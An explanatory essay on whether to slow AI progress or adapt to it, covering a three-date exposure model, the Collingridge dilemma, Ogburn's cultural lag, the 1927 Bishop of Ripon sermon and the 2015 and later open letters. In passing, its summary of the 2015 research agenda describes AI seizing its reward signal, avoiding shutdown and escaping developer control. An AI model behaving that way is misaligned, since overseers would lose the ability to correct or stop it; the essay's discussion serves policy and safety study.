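# Slowing AI Progress or Adapting to It: The Policy Choice and the History of Calls for Restraint

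## What does it mean to slow AI, and what does it mean to adapt to it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people use their intelligence for, such as writing, programming or planning. Much of the current effort goes into large models that learn from vast amounts of data. People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. These models have improved quickly, and each improvement brings new capabilities. Some capabilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds security holes in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them.

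Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to respond to AI progress. Slowing AI means making its capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. Adapting to it means changing laws, institutions, habits and other technology so that those capabilities do less harm when they arrive. Many proposals combine the two. People also often misunderstand each other because "slowing down" can refer to several different policies.

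### Kinds of slowing

Slowing AI can mean slowing research, training, release or use. Research is the search for better methods, which a government could slow, for example, by capping the computing power developers use for it. In training, a developer runs data through a model on large numbers of chips until the model acquires its abilities. Release is the decision about who gets access. A company can slow it by offering a model first to a few testers, then to paying customers, and only later (or never) as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Use is what hospitals, banks, armies and individuals do with the model.

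Slowing one of these does not automatically slow the others. If every company stopped training tomorrow, the models already on sale would keep spreading through the economy. If companies kept training but released nothing, the public would notice little change, while the developers would have systems well ahead of any outside their companies.

Limits on how AI is used are hard to classify. A law that keeps AI out of sentencing decisions slows its spread through the courts but leaves the models as capable as before. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) counts limits on automated decision-making as adaptation, because they don't change the capability or its availability. That seems the cleaner division. Still, someone who wants to "slow AI down" may have this sort of rule in mind, so it is worth asking what they mean before arguing with them.

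Proposals also differ in what has to happen before work resumes. A halt stops an activity and leaves the restart to a later decision. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training models above a stated size, and the simplest kind ends on a set date. A moratorium is an agreed suspension, voluntary or legal, that lasts until stated conditions are met. A permanent ban lasts unless it is repealed. Under pacing, work continues by default, but capabilities advance only as fast as safety work and outside checks can keep up.

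These arrangements fail in different ways. A pause can expire with nothing accomplished. A moratorium with vague conditions can last forever, or end whenever the people who judge the conditions want it to. Pacing works only if someone can tell whether the checks have kept up and has the authority to say no when they have not.

### What counts as adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as anything that lowers the expected harm from AI, given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Training office staff to spot fraudulent emails is adaptation because the model that writes the emails stays the same. The definition excludes a filter that blocks a chatbot's answers about viruses, since the filter changes what users can get out of the model. "Getting ready for AI" would be too loose a definition because it would also cover teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

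Societies have adapted to older technologies. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of British roads, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and partly because walkers took more care. In their other example, smoking, decades passed between wide understanding of its effects and the measures that reduced it. Some adaptation is unplanned, but they say it usually takes deliberate effort. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt, though the word is also commonly used for the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

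### A timeline with three dates

Three dates matter for a dangerous capability such as the automatic discovery of security holes. The first is when somebody shows that a model can do it. The second is when the capability becomes widely available, through cheaper models, open-weight releases or theft. The third is when defences are ready, which in this case means that the owners of important software have found and repaired the worst holes. Harm is most likely between the second date and the third, when many people can attack software that is still vulnerable. Slowing AI moves the first or second date later, while adaptation moves the third earlier.

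The table illustrates this with invented numbers, all measured in months from the day the first demonstration would happen if nobody intervened.

| Policy | First shown | Widely available | Defences ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Release delayed by six months | 0 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Defences ready six months sooner | 0 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Both of these | 0 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
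| First demonstration delayed by six months; defenders wait for it | 6 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| First demonstration delayed by six months; defenders do not wait | 6 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

In the row where the defenders wait, six months of delay achieve nothing, because every step in the sequence happens six months later. Let *d* be the time from the first demonstration to wide availability, and *r* the time from the first demonstration to working defences. The exposed period is *r* − *d*, or zero if the defences are ready before wide availability, so it does not depend on the date of the demonstration. Delay shortens the exposed period only if it lengthens *d*, as a slow release does, or if people use the extra time to prepare for something they have not yet seen.

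They sometimes do prepare in advance. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such work the adaptation buffer. It runs from when people know that a dangerous capability is coming to when it is widely available.

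It is unclear how long the second date will hold. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, according to one estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate in their paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A rule that binds one developer does not stop costs from falling, and as they fall, a rule that binds everybody has to reach more people every year.

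The picture leaves out some things that matter. Defences arrive gradually, and some months of exposure can do more harm than others, since some damage is permanent and one bad week could be enough to cause it. The picture also fits misuse by outsiders much better than it fits loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bernardi and colleagues observe in a footnote that such a case need not involve a "user" at all. If a system could escape its developer's control before anyone else has access to it, the date of wide availability is irrelevant, and safety depends on whether the precautions were in place before the developer built or ran the system.

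### Where slowing and adaptation help each other, and where they compete

Slowing AI and adapting to it make up for each other's weaknesses. Delay is worth little unless people use the time to adapt, and adaptation often needs more time than fast progress allows. Adaptation also gives a delay a natural end, because there is less reason to hold a capability back once the defences against it work. Staged release, in which a company widens access to a model step by step, serves both purposes. It restricts the model's spread, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society longer to adapt.

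But slowing AI and adapting to it also draw on the same budgets. Climate policy has faced a similar division for decades, between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated in 2023 that 27% of climate finance went to preparation. AI policy need not copy that figure, but someone will have to choose one, at least implicitly. Political attention is even scarcer than money. A legislature that spends a year on a training moratorium has probably not spent it on hospital computer systems, and a government that feels well prepared may lose interest in restraint.

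Slowing AI also means giving up some of its benefits. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists, including those who fight disease. Suppose, adding two more invented numbers to the example, that wide availability brings 4 units of benefit a month and each exposed month brings 10 units of harm. Delaying release by six months then avoids 60 units of harm and gives up 24 units of benefit, so the delay is worthwhile. If the harm is only 3 units a month, the same delay avoids 18 units of harm and still gives up 24 units of benefit. Any delay that continues after the defences are ready gives up benefits without avoiding harm. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is therefore about how large the monthly harm would be, which people have to estimate before it happens.

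A delay also hurts defenders if it keeps the best tools from them. The model that finds security holes is also the quickest way to repair them, which is a reason to give it to defenders early rather than withhold it from everyone.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The harms of new technology have long been hard to estimate in advance. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, gave the best-known account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still steer it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

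Control becomes harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it. Firms build products on it, workers train for it, and customers arrange their lives around it.

On the timeline, the dilemma weighs against acting before the first date, when the case for a restriction rests on forecasts, and against waiting until after the second. It applies to adaptation as well as slowing, since defenders who start early have to guess which defences to build. And if people learn about a technology mainly by using it, delaying its use also delays the learning. A limited release partly solves this problem, because it lets a developer and outside observers watch real use while there are still few enough users to change course.

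*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a dilemma in the strict sense, and that one can do justice to both sides of the problem. The argument has some merit, because knowledge grows and control declines gradually, which should leave a period in the middle with a tolerable amount of each. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which is largely about remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and choosing paths that can be reversed. He also thought that a system of many small units leaves more room for manoeuvre than dependence on a few very large ones.

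### Two earlier statements of the problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn called the gap between the second date and the third "cultural lag." He argued that machines and other material things change first, and that the laws and customs for living with them change later, sometimes much later.

Ogburn's main example was the industrial accident. The old law of negligence worked well enough when people used simple tools and accidents were few. He reckoned that American industry had made accidents common by some point between 1850 and 1870. State laws that gave injured workers more or less automatic compensation spread only after 1910, and Ogburn dated the adjustment to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. Applying a later accident rate to the earlier workforce, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. He thought earlier compensation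 laws would have saved some of them, because employers who have to pay for accidents try to prevent them. Germany had passed such a law in the 1880s, so a shorter lag was possible.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records the complaint that cultural lag is a subjective idea, and attributes its long life to letting social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds it unsound as both science and theory. The charge of subjectivity has merit. Ogburn admitted that the starting date was hard to fix because industry grew gradually, and anyone who calls a law late must first decide that it is the right law. The three-date timeline has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide what "ready" means.

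Ogburn wanted to shorten the lag by speeding up the adjustment. Five years later an English bishop raised the possibility of slowing the science. In September 1927 E. A. Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached the customary Sunday sermon to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science at their annual meeting in Leeds. His theme was that science was changing society faster than people could change themselves, according to *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes* (Collins, 1978). Burroughs joked that some of his hearers might lynch him for suggesting that human happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily shrink if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years. The scientists could put their energy into "recovering the lost art of getting on together" and into helping people make ends meet. In a passage printed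 in *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (Sun, Auckland, 1927), he said people could live quite happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further.

In the terms of the AI debate, Burroughs's proposed holiday was a pause on research with an end date, and the freed talent was to go into adaptation. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) noted that he had exempted physiological research, and judged the plan not very practical but the idea behind it "highly respectable".

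Other replies were less patient. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had just given an address in defence of Darwin and took the sermon as an attack on it, though The Spectator pointed out that the sermon never mentioned Darwinism. Keith answered that scientists cannot rest because nothing can, the Sun (Auckland) reported in *No Rest* (1927). The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said that the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains travelling at 40 miles an hour, according to Time's *At Leeds*. Lodge's joke implies that people have raised such alarms before and been wrong. That is a fair point about trains, but it does not address the bishop's claim, which concerned the combined speed of many discoveries and not the danger of any one of them.

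A more substantial answer came later, from the Association's presidents. Collins finds that after 1927 they were almost obliged to spend part of their address on the benefits of science. In 1930 the botanist F. O. Bower described how artificial fertilisers and new strains of wheat had averted the world wheat shortage that the chemist William Crookes had predicted in 1898. His example supports the argument that halting research means forgoing its benefits, since closing chemistry laboratories could leave people hungry.

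In a private letter that same year, Burroughs protested that he had made his remark "with a broad smile". No laboratory closed. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom Collins quotes, thought the angrier scientists had either vastly overestimated the support for a moratorium or seen an advantage in attacking a proposal that was already dead. But speakers at the Association's meetings kept answering the bishop until the Second World War.

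## What did the 2015 open letter ask for, and who signed it?

In January 2015 many of the world's best-known AI researchers signed an open letter asking for more research into the benefits and dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston that works on very large-scale risks, drafted it. The letter did not ask for AI development to slow down, although the same institute asked for a pause in AI training in 2023.

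### Relinquishment, and the warnings of 2014

In April 2000 Wired published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), partly because their products might be able to copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Bishop Burroughs had wanted a ten-year pause in all of physics and chemistry. Joy would have left most of science alone, but he set no date for resuming the work he wanted stopped.

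Joy reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, including adaptation. Moving humanity into space would leave most people behind. Defensive shields seemed no better to him. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought that no defence against these technologies would be ready in time, and that building one would be at least as dangerous as the technology it guarded against.

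Joy's hopeful example was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He said the government saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. He admitted that giving up the new technologies would be harder to verify. Nuclear tests give off measurable radioactivity, and military nuclear work can reasonably be separated from civilian work, but companies would be pursuing robotics and genetics for profit in ordinary laboratories. Inspectors would need access to trade secrets on an unprecedented scale. Joy thought this difficult but possible, provided that scientists also adopted something like the Hippocratic oath and reported violations. The admission weakens his example a good deal, because giving up a weapon is much easier than giving up a technology that much of industry wants to sell.

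In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

Alarm over AI grew in 2014. In October Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, according to the University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark quoted in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*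 (2016) attributed many of the headlines to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*.

### The Puerto Rico conference

At the start of 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Most accounts date the conference to 2–4 January, but the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists arrivals on the evening of Friday 2 January and departures after lunch on Monday 5 January. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the institute, helped to pay for the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission.

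AI developers helped plan the meeting. Its scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before, as well as the research directors of Google and Microsoft. The sessions covered economics, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI system able to improve itself might do so faster and faster. Musk spoke in the session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

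The institute circulated the letter to attendees. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the institute, wanted a text that could unite those who feared superintelligence with those who thought the press was maligning their field. That aim largely explains the mild wording.

### The letter

The letter has four paragraphs. It opens with a short history of AI research and a list of recent successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation. It then describes a "virtuous cycle" in which better performance attracts money that pays for more research. It says the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. The signatories wrote that because AI could achieve so much, it is important to learn how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls", but they did not name the pitfalls.

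In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They said this work would need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists, and could begin at once.

The open letter proposed no cap, delay or condition on further progress. The AI researchers did not suspend any of their work, unlike the biologists who had paused some of their own experiments before meeting at Asilomar in 1975. When the institute later announced its grants, it quoted Tallinn comparing advanced AI to a rocket. He said that the first challenge is to maximise acceleration and that steering also needs attention once the rocket picks up speed, but he did not mention brakes.

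### The research document

The letter came with a longer document of almost the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed the kinds of research they had in mind. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

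"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper attached to the letter, calls for research on which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and how wages will change. It also calls for research on which policies would help people who lose work, such as retraining or a basic income, and whether gross domestic product would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy.

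"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, included legal questions. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits", so liability law could keep a life-saving technology off the road. Other questions concerned privacy, and how a car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property.

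The questions on weapons come closest to calling for restriction. Russell and his co-authors asked whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban on autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban could be enforced, but they left both questions open. The institute published a separate letter later in 2015 that did call for a ban on some such weapons. Russell and his co-authors also suggested standards for judging AI policies in general, including whether compliance can be verified and whether a policy avoids "stifling desirable technology development".

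The part on computer science divides robustness into four problems.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. For example, developers mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against a specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly know, and a system that learns changes after they finish building it.

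Validity concerns whether the specification was the right one. If someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The goal should have been a clean floor. A verification proof doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the behaviour will meet certain requirements if the surroundings meet certain assumptions, and either the requirements or the assumptions may be wrong. Russell and colleagues add that no one can prove a specification correct, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

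Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. The document cites SAFE, a DARPA project to design hardware and software together to make whole classes of exploitable flaws impossible. It might have greatly reduced flaws like the one behind Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 bug, though it would not have stopped every attack.

Control is the ability to correct a system that is already running. The example here is a car that usually drives itself but sometimes has to hand the driving back to a person. Engineers have to work out when the car should do this and how to do it safely.

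A second part of the document considers the same four problems in AI that might one day surpass people at most intellectual work. A system that can rewrite itself is difficult to verify, partly because of limits Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove about itself. A system that learns from rewards may try to seize control of the reward signal. A system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible, and the document recommends studying how to build one.

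Russell and colleagues argued that a "non-negligible" probability of building superintelligence was enough to justify spending money on research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument works well for a modest research budget because the research costs little, so a researcher could sign the letter while doubting that superintelligence was anywhere near. The argument would not by itself justify halting AI development, which costs far more and so needs either a higher probability of disaster or a worse disaster.

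Some of the proposals neither slow AI nor adapt to it. Retraining workers and rewriting liability law are adaptation, but building a corrigible system is not under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because it changes the AI itself. All the proposals aim to develop safeguards sooner without delaying new capabilities. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues vigorously rejected.

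One signatory did write about time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, said in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts expected human-level AI to be at least decades away, and added, "But we need that time." He meant that the work should start early. In 2015 researchers seemed likely to have those decades anyway, so nobody had to ask for them.

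### The signatories

The list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) starts with leading academics in the field, and Russell's name comes first. They include Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international conference organisation. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning (the method behind today's large models), all signed, though by then Hinton also worked for Google and LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

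DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed the letter, as did both founders of the AI firm Vicarious and several Google staff. Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed.

In 2015 there were far fewer AI safety researchers than there are now, and most worked at a few small institutes. Bostrom signed the letter, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student. Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the astronomer Martin Rees also signed, and their names drew the publicity.

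These signatories later went in very different directions. Hassabis became head of Google DeepMind, which Google formed from its two main AI laboratories in 2023, and Suleyman went to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human judgements of their answers, and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak all signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. Since both future heads of AI companies and future campaigners against superintelligence signed the 2015 letter, we can infer little from it about what any of them thought of the speed of progress.

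### How many signed, and when

Published counts range from about 70 to more than 11,000. They differ mainly because people went on signing for months.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The first press reports soon gave larger numbers, such as "more than 1000" technologists and researchers in CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. By 18 January the total had passed 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015). The AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, printed the letter in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note giving nearly 7,000 signatures by press time. Russell and colleagues put the number at over 8,000. The counter on the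 institute's page is at 11,251, but the text below it still gives "over 8,000", presumably because nobody updated it.

The signatories became more varied as their number grew. The first 70 or so were specialists. By the winter, people who described themselves as journalists, filmmakers, artists and health-care workers had also signed, according to AI Magazine's editor. The largest total therefore shows how widely the letter spread, but the early names are better evidence of what experts were willing to endorse.

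The institute's page also dates the letter's publication to 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. Jesse Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter on the institute's site on 11 January. The October date probably comes from a reorganisation of the website, since the institute's announcement of its grants has the same date at the top but 1 July in its text.

### Headlines and objections

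The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", though no one had pledged to do so. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the headline a falsehood and the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". It also criticized reporters at the BBC and CNET for quoting Musk and Hawking without interviewing the people who wrote the letter. The CIO report summarized the research document soberly, but its subheading described AI as "developing beyond human control".

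Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both texts, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm this sort of coverage. He called superintelligence "one angle that you could worry about" but said it was not a big worry for him and his colleagues. He worried more about ordinary systems that reach their goals in ways nobody anticipated, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

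The reporters had some excuse for their headlines, which were wrong about what the signatories had promised to do but less wrong about what some of them feared. The research document does discuss superintelligent machines and the loss of control, and its most famous supporters had said much more frightening things a few months before. When Musk then gave money and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

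Several signatories thought the fear of AI was itself the problem. Dileep George of Vicarious told Popular Science that the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public, and LeCun thought human-level AI was so difficult that superintelligence could be set aside for the foreseeable future. Bengio worried that "fear-mongering" might drive away students and investors or even inspire attacks on researchers. George's co-founder, Scott Phoenix, who also signed the letter, was asked how much effort Vicarious spent guarding against superintelligence. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) summarized his answer as none at all.

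These researchers knew better than most people how badly the systems of 2015 worked. That made them good judges of the next few years, but it helped them less in judging the next few decades. Bengio, one of the signatories, changed his views enough to sign the pause letter eight years later.

### Musk's gift

On 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. In the announcement, which Robohub republished as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015).

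Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share roughly $7 million over up to three years, according to Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). About $6 million of this came from Musk and $1,186,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The institute kept Musk's remaining $4 million for the areas that proved most promising.

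Three of the projects tried to have AI systems learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions. Dietterich studied how a learning system might recognise a situation its designers did not foresee and then behave cautiously. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000 and that a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre was to get $1.5 million. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace estimated that this and one even smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

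Musk's gift was a lot of money for a field with so few full-time researchers, but very little for the AI industry. Google had paid $400 million, forty times as much, for DeepMind alone.

### What the letter changed

Of the letter's possible effects, Musk's donation has the best evidence behind it. Musk cited the researchers' agreement as his reason for giving, and Kumar's announcement gives the same account. But Musk might well have given the money anyway, since he was calling AI a grave threat before the letter was written, already advised CSER, and had just spoken at the conference. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* traces the events from the conference to the gift to the call for proposals, which it describes as an important step for a "nascent field".

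The letter may also have made work on AI safety more respectable. That is plausible given who signed, but hard to demonstrate, because nobody knows how many of them would have signed a year earlier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, presents many of its directions as approaches to the broader priorities in the 2015 research document. This is evidence of continuity, though some of this research would surely have happened without the letter.

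There is no sign that the letter slowed AI development. It placed no obligation on the companies whose leaders signed it. In December 2015 Musk and another signatory, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, which was consistent with what they had signed.

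## How did later letters move from research priorities to a slower pace?

The signatories of the January 2015 letter wanted more research and did not ask for any change in the speed of AI progress. Over the next eleven years, researchers, company heads and members of the public signed six other prominent appeals. The first, in 2015, concerned weapons, and the second, in 2017, concerned general principles. In March 2023, thousands of people asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development, in case they were needed.

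### Weapons and principles, 2015 to 2017

The Future of Life Institute published its second letter only six months after its first. AI and robotics researchers announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on 28 July at a conference in Buenos Aires. Unlike the first letter, it called for a prohibition, "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This meant weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description. It did not include cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because a person picks their targets.

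The signatories feared these weapons mainly because they would be cheap. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but any major army could mass-produce autonomous weapons, and terrorists and dictators would sooner or later buy them on the black market. The best-known counter-argument was that robots spare the lives of the soldiers they replace. The signatories answered that a country with fewer soldiers to lose goes to war more easily. They also cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as evidence that scientists can support successful bans. That precedent is weaker support than it seems, because a ban on cheap weapons is also hard to police.

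Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter* counted more than a thousand early signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later reported 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 worked in AI or robotics, and the counter on its site has since passed 34,000. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". The talks have moved slowly, and at a New York forum that the institute co-sponsored in September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty.

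In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and scholars to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. They produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23, mostly about the aims and values of AI research. Two concern its pace. Under the fifth, development teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid progress. Neither requires anyone to slow down, but the signatories treated competition between developers as a danger, which the January 2015 letter had not done.

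According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, again including Musk and Hawking. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, noted that the principles required explanations only when an AI system had caused harm or taken part in a court's decision. He thought this was much too narrow for systems that would change society in ways people could not easily perceive.

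### Six months, then one sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within days the Future of Life Institute had written an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), with advice from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and had to include every important developer. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

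The letter covered only the training of the most powerful systems, so companies could keep selling existing models and doing other research. During the pause, they and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter is less clear about what would happen if six months passed without such protocols. Its call for a pause of "at least" six months suggests a longer wait, but the signatories named nobody to decide when it should end.

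The signatories also asked for measures to help society adapt, including liability for harm, ways of marking AI-generated content, and institutions to deal with economic disruption. They based their case for the pause partly on OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

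The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak, the physicist John Hopfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, also signed. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch. The total reached 27,565 by early May and later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were false because the text leaked before the institute had a good way to verify them.

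The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the main objections two days after the letter made the news. Some critics thought the letter fed hype about AI. The institute replied that GPT-4 was already competitive with people at many tasks, and that the consequences would be profound if more general systems arrived soon. Others complained that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The institute said it was working on those harms too.

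Two of the objections concerned the design of the pause. One was that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. The other was that other countries would catch up, and the institute answered that six months was too short for that. But it also conceded that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause would end before they were finished. The institute hoped that rival companies would at least use the time to start coordinating.

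No such pause followed. Musk, who had signed, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that experts found it hard to voice their most serious worries, and that it wanted to show them how many others shared those worries.

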